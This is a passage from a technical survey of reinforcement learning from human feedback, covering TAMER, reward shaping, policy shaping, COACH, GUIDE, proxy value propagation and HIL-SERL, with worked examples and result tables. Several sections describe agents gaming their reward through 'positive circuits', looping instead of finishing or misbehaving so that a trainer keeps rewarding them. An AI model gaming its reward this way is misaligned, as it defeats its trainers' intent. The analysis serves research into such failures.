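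Agents did worse as the discount factor rose. Significantly more of them reached the water all five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Each group had only 7 to 10 people after the researchers excluded unusable sessions, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. The researchers also searched the 42 feedback models for loops with positive total feedback, and 35 of the models (83%) had at least one. Half of the trainers who had mostly punished their agents had still created such a loop.

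Trainers tried to adapt. All trainers of myopic agents gave more reward than punishment, but most of those with γ = 0.99 or γ = 1 agents gave more punishment than reward. One person in the γ = 0.9 group noticed that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The more successful trainers of far-sighted agents had, in effect, learned to withhold reward.

These results help explain why every earlier system trained on human reward, as Knox and Stone found, discounted the future more heavily than usual. When a program supplies the reward, researchers rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Cobot used 0.7, the simulated kitchen robot Sophie used 0.75, and a robot trained by voice used 0.9. A controller for a prosthetic limb used 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so reward one second ahead had a weight of only 0.13. In the frog's maze, where each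 move took 0.8 seconds, the same discount factor gives reward one second ahead a weight of about 0.99.

Knox and Stone suggested in an earlier report on these experiments, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, that this kind of feedback might need a name other than "reward" if γ = 0 turned out to be ideal.

### What myopia costs

A myopic agent can still behave with foresight if its trainer thinks ahead. Knox and Stone explained when they introduced TAMER that an attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects before judging it, so the agent doesn't have to work them out. But the trainer then has more to do. If a trainer rewards the cart only for entering the dock, a cart with γ = 0 learns which way to go from square 3 but nothing about squares 1 and 2, so the trainer has to show approval of the right move in every square.

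The agent also never learns the goal of its moves. If something blocks the route, it has no incentive to find another, and it can't discover a better route than the one its trainer had in mind. With a high discount factor, a single reward at the dock would be enough to specify the goal.

To get these benefits without the positive circuits, Knox and Stone changed the task so that it never ended. When the frog reached the water, it reappeared at the start. The agent treated this as an ordinary move, so reaching the goal no longer prevented it from receiving more praise.

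The same change would fix the corridor. If the cart returns to square 1 on reaching the dock, always moving right earns +1 per move forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. The loop next to the dock is still worth only 24.6. More generally, if a trainer adds a constant k to every reward in a task that never ends, the value of every policy rises by k/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. In a task that ends, a longer run collects k more times, so a positive k favours delay.

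Knox and Stone repeated the maze study in this form, with about 20 people per group. Performance was now similar for all discount factors below 1, and the group with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. They describe this as the first consistently successful live training of a far-sighted agent by human reward.

The researchers tested what the successful agents had learned. They first started each agent from ten different squares off the best route, and 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the water from all ten. Then they blocked the best route near the water. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 agents with γ = 0.9 and none with lower values. Some of the difference in the first test could be because the agents had visited different squares during training, but the results suggest that the far-sighted agents had learned something about where the goal was,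 as well as which moves people approved of.

This success depended on updating every state's value evenly, which is practical only in small tasks. Q-learning and Sarsa mainly update the states an agent visits. To study this kind of learning, Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER that concentrated its updates on states near the agent. In the never-ending maze with γ = 0.99, this version took an average of 272 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for ordinary VI-TAMER.

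Knox and Stone think generous feedback was again the cause. All values start at 0, so praise makes familiar states look better than unvisited ones, and the agent stays where it has already been. The trainer then has no chance to praise the moves near the goal. Here the algorithm does contribute to the failure, because the agent avoids states whose values it has not learned. Higher starting values would encourage it to explore, but Knox and Stone warn that exploring for long against the trainer's wishes would make the agent seem unable to learn.

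Another idea is to make all feedback negative, so that the agent has a reason to finish quickly. This works only if every ending is good. In another experiment, the researchers added a pit closer to the start than the water was. An agent that received only punishment would do best by falling into the pit as soon as possible.

Surprisingly, when the task in that experiment ended at the water or the pit, the version with uneven updates was more successful than ordinary VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspected that it was worse at finding positive circuits, and so less likely to get stuck in one. They recommended myopic learning for practical use and left far-sighted learning from human reward as a research problem.

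### Potential-based shaping

Many agents already have a reward from their task, such as a game score, and use human feedback only to learn faster. Adding the feedback to the task's reward as a bonus is a form of reward shaping. Shaping can create positive circuits, loops that an agent can repeat to keep gaining reward, even when no person is involved. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for progress towards a goal, learned to ride in circles.

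Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that expresses how promising it is, and the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. States that end the run have a potential of 0. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

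because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the path is a loop, sₙ and s₀ are the same state, and with γ = 1 the total is exactly 0.

With γ below 1, the bonuses around a loop don't total exactly 0, but they still can't make looping more attractive than finishing. Suppose the cart's three squares have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and γ = 0.99. Entering the dock from square 3 brings a bonus of 0 − 3 = −3. Stepping back to square 2 brings 0.99 × 2 − 3 = −1.02, and stepping forward again brings 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. One round trip is worth −1.02 + 0.99 × 0.97, or about −0.06, and repeating it forever is worth −3. Since the bonus is the same either way, finishing is better because of the task's own +1 at the dock.

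In general, the bonus lowers every policy's return from state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

The bonus helps because it arrives early. The cart gets +0.98 for its first move right from square 1, long before the dock's reward would have affected the estimates for that square. For a Q-learning agent that stores its estimates in a table, the effect is the same as starting each estimate at Φ(s) instead of 0. The choice of potential can therefore affect learning speed even when it doesn't affect the final policy. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 11, 12 and 13 for squares 1, 2 and 3, the move from square 2 to square 3 brings 0.9 × 13 − 12 = −0.3, so an agent whose estimates start at 0 would at first lower its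 estimate for a move toward the dock.

People judge actions, and their judgements rarely have this form. With γ = 1, any potential-based bonus adds up to 0 around a loop, but the trainer's −0.5 and +1 add up to +0.5, so no choice of Φ can reproduce them. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to translate any reward function into potential-based form, aiming to keep the guarantee.

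Even a perfect translation would limit trainers, because if the best policy stays the same, feedback can speed up learning but can't change what the agent finally learns to do. If a trainer teaches the cart to avoid a wet patch of floor that the task reward doesn't cover, the cart will gradually stop avoiding it.

Many designers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses that can change the best policy. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) used a similar bonus based on human feedback in two Atari games. People labelled actions and states in recorded play as good or bad, and a group of neural networks learned to predict the labels. The agent received a bonus of 1 if it chose the action the networks rated best and the networks agreed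 closely enough, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scored about 180 in *Bowling*, compared with about 150 for a human expert, and matched an expert in *Skiing*. Other deep reinforcement learning methods did poorly in both games. Because the bonus is never negative, any loop containing a rewarded action has a positive total bonus. The high scores suggest that this did little harm in these two games, but they don't show that it would be harmless in a task where the agent can put off finishing.

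### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoided the problem by not turning feedback into reward at all. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether an action is the best one in that state. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

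P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. Equal numbers of both labels give 0.5. Additional "right" labels make the agent more certain that an action is right but don't increase the action's value. Accumulating feedback as reward made it attractive for the cart to go back and forth next to the dock. When the same feedback is used to estimate probabilities instead, each round adds a "wrong" label for stepping back, and after three rounds the probability that stepping back is right has fallen to about 0.02.

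The agent also learns from the task's reward, using a form of Q-learning that estimates how likely each action is to be the best. To choose an action, it multiplies this probability by the one based on the trainer's feedback, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose Q-learning gives moving right a probability of 0.4 and moving left 0.6, while the trainer has labelled moving right "right" twice and moving left "wrong" once, which gives probabilities of 0.94 and 0.20. The products are 0.4 × 0.94 and 0.6 × 0.20, so the cart moves right with a probability of about 0.76. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version in which each state has only one right action, so praise for one action also counts against the others.

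They compared Advise with reward shaping and with two methods from earlier work that included Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. Action biasing adds the feedback to an action's estimate only when the agent chooses what to do, and control sharing sometimes lets the feedback alone decide. The teacher was a program that knew the right action in each state. The table shows the gain over learning without feedback during 300 games, where 0 is no gain and 1 is the largest possible:

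| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, imperfect feedback | Frogger, imperfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Perfect feedback was always correct and followed every action. In the imperfect case, the teacher responded half the time and was right 80% of the time. Advise did best with perfect feedback, but with imperfect feedback it came third in Pac-Man.

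Reward shaping also produced loops. In Frogger, where the player has to cross a road, agents could loop endlessly if a "right" label was worth more than 1 point, so its value had to stay at or below 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost chased it away.

Advise needs an estimate of C, and a bad estimate can hurt performance. When the true value was 0.8 and the estimate was 0.55, the agent gained almost nothing from feedback. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these tests, but it lets a single wrong label rule out a good action. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy.

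Human teachers did better than a simulated one when Cederborg and colleagues tested the algorithm with 26 people and an assumed C of 0.7. On one Pac-Man board, agents averaged 426 points without feedback, 444 with the simulated teacher and 462 with people. On another, the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated teacher judged moves by a single winning strategy and marked other good moves as wrong, while people accepted several ways to win. People lost their advantage when they were told that the agent would count silence as approval.

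This was an easy test of human feedback in some respects. People judged recorded games that paused after each action, so it was clear which action each judgment referred to. They also gave all their feedback before the agent began learning, so the feedback couldn't change in response to what the agent learned.

The formula would be less reliable in live training because it treats each label as independent evidence. Cederborg and colleagues point out that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. With C = 0.7, if a trainer mistakenly approves of a bad action five times, the formula gives it a 0.99 probability of being right. Labels can also cancel out when a trainer's standards change. If a trainer approves of a detour five times while the agent is clumsy and criticises it five times once the agent has improved, the formula gives the agent no information about the detour.

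The kitchen study showed that many trainers also want to guide the agent. *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019) presents an agent that takes spoken instructions about which action to choose. In an experiment with human participants, this agent could collect more reward than one using policy shaping and frustrate people less.

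## Treating feedback as a judgement relative to current behaviour

When a trainer says "good", they may mean "better than what you usually do". Such feedback is an estimate of the action's advantage, not a reward to collect or a permanent label for the action. In Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), MacGlashan and colleagues therefore replace the learned critic of an actor-critic method with the trainer.

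### From advantage to update

The policy gradient theorem multiplies ∇ log π(a|s) by the Q-value of the action taken, and subtracting a baseline v(s) leaves the average update unchanged. The agent can therefore use the trainer's feedback f directly, as long as its average satisfies

E[f] = Qπ(s,a) − v(s)

If v(s) is the value of the state, the right-hand side is the advantage. The update is then

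θ ← θ + αf ∇ log π(a|s)

This contains no critic and no discount factor. As with TAMER, the trainer has to consider long-term effects.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH converges to a local optimum of the expected discounted reward if the feedback equals the Q-value or the advantage under the current policy. This condition is demanding because, in practice, trainers can't observe the learner's policy directly and have to guess it from the actions they have seen.

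Advantage feedback changes as the agent improves. Suppose a robot can take three routes with Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. While it nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about +1. Once it nearly always takes the best route, the middle route's advantage is about −1, so the trainer should now punish what they used to reward. The best route's advantage falls from +2 to 0, so praise for it tapers off.

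Advantage feedback also avoids the positive circuits of the previous section. For a fixed policy, the advantage is

A(s,a) = E[r + γVπ(s′)] − Vπ(s)

which is the task's reward plus a potential-based bonus with Vπ as the potential. Take the cart in its corridor with even odds in every square, γ = 0.9 and a reward of +1 at the dock. From square 3, entering the dock has an advantage of +0.33. Stepping back has an advantage of −0.33, and stepping forward again +0.225. Repeating that loop forever is worth −0.67, so even an agent that adds up this feedback does better by finishing. But this holds only while the policy, and therefore the feedback, stays the same.

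### The size of an update

With a softmax policy, feedback f changes the chosen action's preference by αf(1 − π), where α is the learning rate and π is the action's current probability. If α = 0.05 and the feedback is +1, the preference rises by 0.025 when the probability is 0.5, and by 0.005 when it is 0.9. Updates therefore shrink as the action becomes more likely, even if the trainer keeps praising it just as much. If the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and the preferences stay the same.

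The same factor makes it slow to unlearn an action the agent strongly prefers. If an agent with two actions chooses one with probability 0.9, it takes about 100 criticisms of −1 to lower that probability to 0.5. Starting from 0.99, it takes about 1,000.

A trainer who praises every action equally does less harm than one might expect. Suppose every action earns +1 and the policy chooses one of two actions with probability 0.9. Nine times in ten, the agent takes that action and its preference rises by 0.005. One time in ten, the agent takes the other action and the first action's preference falls by 0.045. These changes cancel out on average, but not if the agent always takes its most probable action, because then it receives praise only for that action.

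### Real-time COACH

Real-time COACH adapts the update for agents that act faster than trainers can respond. At each step, it adds up any feedback the trainer has just given, so several quick presses count as stronger feedback. It uses a fixed delay to account for the trainer's reaction time, and the eligibility traces described earlier to spread the feedback over recent actions.

In MacGlashan and colleagues' robot study, the delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. Presses of +1 and −1 used a trace with λ = 0.95. A separate +4 button used λ = 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier still counted 83% as much as the latest one. The trainer could use that button to reward a whole sequence of behaviour.

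But with traces, the agent goes back to adding up feedback. The total credit for an action is the feedback at that step, plus λ times the feedback at the next step, plus λ² times the feedback after that, and so on, so λ works like a discount factor. If the feedback is the advantage, the later terms average 0 and only add noise. If the trainer instead gives +1 for every move towards the dock and −0.5 for every move away, a λ above about 0.82 brings back the positive circuit.

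Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, also found that COACH doesn't give less weight to later steps in a run, even though the policy gradient for discounted reward requires it. In their example, going right brings a reward of 10 immediately, while going left brings 4 and then 10. Right is better if γ is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1.

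Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ and uses a trace that doesn't fade. They argue that it converges with any of three types of feedback: the task's reward, the advantage, or a label of 1 for the right action and 0 for a wrong one. However, the argument for right-or-wrong labels relies on the run never ending. With such labels and γ = 0.99, in a corridor that ends at the dock, moving back and forth beside the dock would be worth about 50, while entering it would be worth only 1 because that ends the run.

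### A comparison with simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH in a grid of 8 by 5 squares. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other end of the same edge without crossing the six squares in between. No people took part. A program gave one of three types of feedback:

- **Task feedback:** +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden square and 0 otherwise.
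- **Action feedback:** the same, plus +1 for each move that matched an optimal policy.
- **Improvement feedback:** the exact advantage under the learner's current policy, calculated from the task's rewards.

Q-learning used γ = 0.99, and COACH used a trace with λ = 0, so feedback affected only the latest action. The researchers ran each combination 99 times, stopped any episode after 1,000 steps, and compared the median number of steps to the goal.

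| Algorithm | Task feedback | Action feedback | Improvement feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned the task | Performed poorly because of positive circuits | Struggled for most of training; 14% of runs still did poorly after 100 episodes |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Slightly better than COACH | Very poor at first; 29% of runs timed out in all 100 episodes |
| COACH | Poor with λ = 0; reasonable with λ = 0.9, but slower than Q-learning | Performed well | Performed best |

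Each algorithm did well with the feedback it was designed for. Under task feedback, almost every move received 0, so TAMER and COACH with λ = 0 could not credit the moves that led to the goal. Under action feedback, Q-learning learned not to finish, because it could collect more reward that way.

Changing feedback was probably the problem for both Q-learning and TAMER under improvement feedback. When a Q-learning agent changed its policy, the advantages changed too, so its estimates combined rewards from different policies. TAMER's estimates similarly included judgements of policies it had abandoned. TAMER's median performance still became comparable to COACH's after about 10 episodes, so the failures in 29% of runs were not typical.

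These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the program calculated the advantage from the learner's actual policy, which no human trainer can see, so COACH received exactly the feedback its convergence claim requires. Second, the update rule printed for TAMER adds a fifth of each label to the estimate without first subtracting the current prediction. If the experiment used that rule, its results are weaker evidence about ordinary TAMER.

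Shah and colleagues got a different result for Q-learning in a 10 by 10 grid. Over ten runs of 150 episodes, it did well with all three types of feedback they tested, including the advantage, while TAMER had trouble with the advantage and did badly with the task's reward. They suggest that carefully lowering Q-learning's learning rate might let the policy and the feedback converge together, but they have no proof. Q-learning can therefore learn from advantage feedback in some small tasks, but nobody has shown under what conditions it will.

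### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller and couldn't see the image features the robot used to make decisions.

The robot learned to approach a pink ball when it was far away and back off when it was close, to hide from the ball, and to follow it. It also learned two behaviours that the trainer built up in stages. In the first, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately taught it to do the same with a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them. In the second, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave feedback of +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without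 the ball to lead it.

COACH learned each of the five behaviours in under two minutes. TAMER, with the same image features, learned the first three but not the two staged ones. It tended to forget old behaviour while learning something new, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback.

The study shows that COACH can work on a real robot with noisy images, but it is weak evidence that COACH suits people in general. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used training techniques that COACH was designed to support. Someone who gave steady, consistent labels might have got better results from TAMER.

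### When praise makes an agent unlearn

The researchers constructed a case to explain TAMER's forgetting. They first taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick rewards that added up to a large number. They then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it drove forward.

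Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for moving, and the trainer then praises staying with feedback of 1. TAMER moves its prediction for staying towards 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction falls from 4 to 2.5, so TAMER now prefers moving. With a learning rate of 0.2, it falls to 3.4 after the first round of praise and 2.92 after the second, so TAMER prefers moving after two rounds. In COACH, any positive feedback makes staying more probable.

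TAMER treats the 1 as a measurement of how good staying is, whereas the trainer probably meant "yes, still right". Other methods based on Q-values can avoid this mistake. *Policy Shaping*'s Advise algorithm, for example, counts "right" labels as evidence. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an advantage inside a deep Q-network, defined as the gap between the judged action's Q-value and the best one. Praise means this gap should be 0. If the estimates are 4 for staying and 3 for moving, praise for staying changes nothing because its gap is already 0, while praise for moving closes a gap of 1.

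### Do people give advantage feedback?

COACH's interpretation has become influential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it beyond human feedback and describes any signal measured against the learner's current ability as more like an advantage than a fixed reward. But the virtual-dog experiment supports only part of COACH's interpretation, since people punished even a dog whose behaviour had not changed.

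Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) propose another explanation in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. The team, which included Ho and Littman, who also worked on COACH, used positive circuits (loops of actions that earn net positive reward) to test whether people use reward as an incentive or as a message about which action is correct. A teacher offering incentives should avoid or remove these loops, but a teacher sending messages has no reason to. In three sets of experiments, participants judged individual actions by virtual dogs, taught a dog that improved according to a script, and trained learning algorithms live. The participants showed a strong bias towards using feedback as a message.

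This is also a problem for a strict advantage interpretation. As the corridor example showed, advantages under a fixed policy can't make a loop worthwhile unless the task itself rewards looping. Feedback that someone gives while the policy is changing could still make such loops worthwhile, so the finding doesn't rule out the advantage interpretation altogether. But people seem to mean "that was the right move" at least as often as "that was better than usual".

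A trainer may also judge behaviour against a fixed standard. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) cites evidence that people rate behaviour relative to their expectations, but it simulates such ratings by comparing the agent with an expert. A detour is always a mistake by that standard, whereas COACH treats it as good if the agent used to do worse.

COACH allows a trainer to be strict in one state and lenient in another, because v(s) can differ between states. But it can go wrong when the trainer applies different standards to actions in the same state. Suppose a trainer gives a detour +0.5 because the robot used to crash there, but gives the direct route no feedback because the robot is supposed to take it. COACH then makes the detour more probable, although the direct route is better. Shah and colleagues' proofs don't cover this case, because they assume that the trainer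 sticks to one type of feedback.

### Deep COACH and old feedback

The robot's policy was a linear function of hand-designed image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from images. They first trained part of the network to compress 10,000 images from the video game Minecraft, so human feedback had to train only two small layers.

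When Arumugam and colleagues ran ordinary COACH for comparison, the agent occasionally became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. This is an extreme version of the habit that takes 1,000 criticisms to break. Deep COACH adds a bonus for keeping the action probabilities close together, so a few presses are enough to change which action is most probable. The agent always takes the most probable action, because random choices would make its behaviour hard for a trainer to judge.

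Deep COACH also reuses feedback. It stores short sequences of up to ten steps, each ending when the trainer presses +1 or −1, and trains on 16 of them at a time. It weights each stored action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the action's probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, it counts for a quarter as much.

This weighting corrects for how often the current policy would take the action, but not for a change in the trainer's standards. If the trainer originally gave a detour +1 because it was better than crashing, the agent will keep reinforcing the detour after the trainer has begun to expect the direct route. Reusing feedback saves the trainer effort, but it conflicts with the idea that feedback is relative to current behaviour.

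Two of the researchers trained the agent to do two tasks in a Minecraft room, finding a gold block and walking clockwise around the edge. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback presses. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block reliably within a few episodes. On the walking task, Deep COACH learned a regular patrol, while Deep TAMER stopped frequently and sometimes got stuck turning back and forth. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the turning to overlapping credit for successive presses, so it isn't clear evidence against TAMER's interpretation of feedback.

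The Deep COACH agent occasionally cut across the room after updates from stored feedback, but it usually recovered within a few more updates. In some Deep TAMER runs, the agent never recovered from forgetting. Feedback to the Deep COACH agent was mostly negative at first and almost stopped once the agent behaved correctly. The advantage interpretation predicts this pattern, but the trainers knew the algorithm and had reason to give feedback that way. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with inexperienced trainers for later work.

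### Feedback as reward again: GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 inexperienced trainers. The trainers gave continuous feedback by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale while an agent played bowling, searched a maze for treasure, or chased another player through a maze.

GUIDE adds this feedback to the game's own reward instead of treating it as an advantage. It learns with DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm that uses a learned Q-function to train a policy, with a discount factor of 0.99. After ten minutes, a neural network that had learned to predict the trainer's feedback replaced the trainer, and the agent trained for another ten minutes. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG without human feedback. GUIDE also beat a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers had adapted to continuous actions.

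This success is surprising, given how badly far-sighted agents did with human reward in the frog's maze. The game's reward probably helped. Each step in the maze games subtracts 1 point, and reaching the target adds 10. The feedback ranged from −1 to 1, so even with full praise, a step that didn't reach the target could never total more than 0, which rules out a positive circuit. Episodes also ended after 15 seconds. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare GUIDE with COACH, so their results don't show that treating feedback as reward works better than treating it as an advantage.

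*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) re-examined feedback from the same 50 people and found that a person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at least 100 time steps apart. Ji and Chen think that trainers reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. That would make the feedback policy-dependent, but tiredness or lapses of attention could also produce inconsistent scores. Evidence of policy dependence would have to show that scores for the same behaviour fall as the agent improves.

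A trainer's changing standards can mislead a model that learns to predict the scores directly, as GUIDE's does. If a trainer gives a detour +0.5 early on and the direct route +0.2 several minutes later, the model will learn that the detour is better. Pref-GUIDE compares only scores from the same five-second window, assuming that the trainer's standard hardly changes in that time. Each window contains ten scores, which make 45 pairs, and scores that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as a tie. A reward model then learns from these comparisons. Pref-GUIDE never compares the early detour with the later direct route, but the reward model can learn which is better only if both appear close together at some point.

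Agents trained on comparisons beat GUIDE in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. Comparing scores from the whole session instead of short windows made performance worse, which supports the idea that trainers' standards drift. But with all 50 trainers, the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. Comparing nearby scores can correct for a slow change in standards, but it can't correct for careless feedback.

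Ji and Chen's solution was to train a separate reward model for each person and take a vote of all 50 models on each comparison. Agents trained on the votes did best in every game, and in both maze games they beat agents trained on a detailed reward designed by experts. Voting suits these games because everyone wants the agent to find the same target. Cobot's users wanted different things from the same agent, so a vote would have hidden their disagreement.

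## Learning when a person takes over or interrupts

Suppose the cart in square 3 is about to move left, away from its dock, and a trainer takes the controls and moves it right instead. The takeover signals that the cart's action was bad and the trainer's was better. It also adds a move to the training data that the cart's policy didn't choose, and only some algorithms can learn directly from such a move.

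### Using actions the policy did not choose

Q-learning is off-policy, so the trainer's move raises its estimate for moving right just as the cart's own move would.

Plain policy gradient methods are on-policy, meaning they assume that the current policy chose the actions in the data. If the policy moves right with probability 0.1 and the trainer always does, moves to the right appear in the data ten times too often. The standard correction is an importance weight, the same probability ratio that Deep COACH applies to stored feedback. Here it is 0.1/1 = 0.1. Over a takeover of three such moves, the weights multiply to 0.001, so the most useful corrections have the least effect on the policy. The trainer's probabilities are also unknown, so the designer has to estimate them.

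The usual alternative is a separate imitation loss, −log π(a|s), where a is the trainer's action. With a softmax policy, minimizing this loss raises the preference for moving right in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, ten times as much as the importance-weighted update for a return of 1. However, an agent that only imitates also copies the trainer's mistakes.

The trainer stopped the agent before it could move left, so Q-learning has no reward or next state to learn from, and its estimate for that move stays the same.

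### Proxy value propagation

One option is to give the agent a reward of +1 for the trainer's action and −1 for the action the trainer overrode. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, explain why this fails. The −1 can't be used in a Q-learning update, because the overridden action was never carried out and so has no next state. The agent also receives +1 for as long as the trainer is in control, so it earns the most reward by behaving badly enough to keep the trainer in control. In a preliminary experiment, their agent learned nothing useful, however much help it got.

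Their solution is to label the Q-values themselves. If the agent chose aₙ in state s and the person overrode it with aₕ, the method adds this loss:

[Q(s,aₕ) − 1]² + [Q(s,aₙ) + 1]²

For every step the agent or the person carried out, it also adds a temporal-difference loss without any reward:

[Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′)]²

In the corridor, a takeover in square 3 sets the value of moving right there to +1 and moving left to −1. With γ = 0.9, the temporal-difference loss then gives moving right a value of 0.9 in square 2 and 0.81 in square 1. These match the true Q-values from the first section, although the cart never received a reward. In practice the values would be lower, because the temporal-difference loss also lowers the value of the labelled move, but their order would be the same.

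The formula can also send the cart back to where it was once corrected. Suppose the trainer has taken over only in square 1, to keep the cart out of the storeroom. Moving right from square 1 is then worth about 1, so moving left from square 2 is worth 0.9, while entering the dock is worth 0 because the run ends there. The cart will therefore return to square 1 unless the trainer takes over in squares 2 and 3 as well. The values measure how close the cart is to a place where a person has shown it what to do, so they are a good guide only if the person keeps correcting it.

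Peng and colleagues store the agent's steps and the person's steps in separate buffers and draw half of every training batch from each. This keeps rare but important corrections, such as how to pull away at the start of a drive, from becoming too small a share of the training data as the agent's steps accumulate. The agent always takes its highest-valued action, because people found random actions tiring to supervise.

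In the MetaDrive driving simulator, a person with a keyboard took over when necessary. The agents then drove alone in test environments they had not trained on:

| Method | Training steps | Steps controlled by a person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 85.7% |
| The same without the temporal-difference loss | 40,500 | 13,500 | 22.0% |
| Imitation with extra weight on takeovers | 45,000 | 35,800 | 46.5% |
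| HG-DAgger (imitates the person's actions) | 51,000 | 39,000 | 4.5% |
| TD3 (off-policy actor-critic, simulator's reward) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 70% |

Training took about an hour in a version with a gamepad. In another simulator, CARLA, agents learned to drive within 30 minutes and reached a 73% success rate. Training in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* took 16 minutes. The researchers repeated the other human-trained methods less often and reported the best saved version of each agent, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 85.7% to 22.0% is large enough to suggest that spreading the labels to other states matters a great deal. The method assumes the person always acts well, and Peng and colleagues found that poor human driving damages learning.

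### HIL-SERL on real robots

HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a reward for the task and uses takeovers to help the robot find it. Training goes as follows:

1. An operator controls the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns to tell them apart and then supplies the reward, which is positive on completion and 0 otherwise.
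2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and these demonstrations go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. The operator's steps go into both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer for practice data. The robot's own steps go only into the second.
4. Each training batch takes half its data from each buffer. A critic learns Q-values from it, and the policy moves towards actions that the critic rates highly.

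The critic's target is r + γQ(s′,a′), with a′ drawn from the robot's current policy even if the operator chose the next action. This makes HIL-SERL an off-policy actor-critic method, although a deep Q-network controls the gripper in tasks that involve grasping. In HIL-SERL, the value of an operator's action rises only if the action leads to success, whereas proxy value propagation labels the operator's action as good. The robot can therefore drop a clumsy correction once it finds something better.

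Luo and colleagues compared it with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice runs and a similar number of takeovers:

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
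| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

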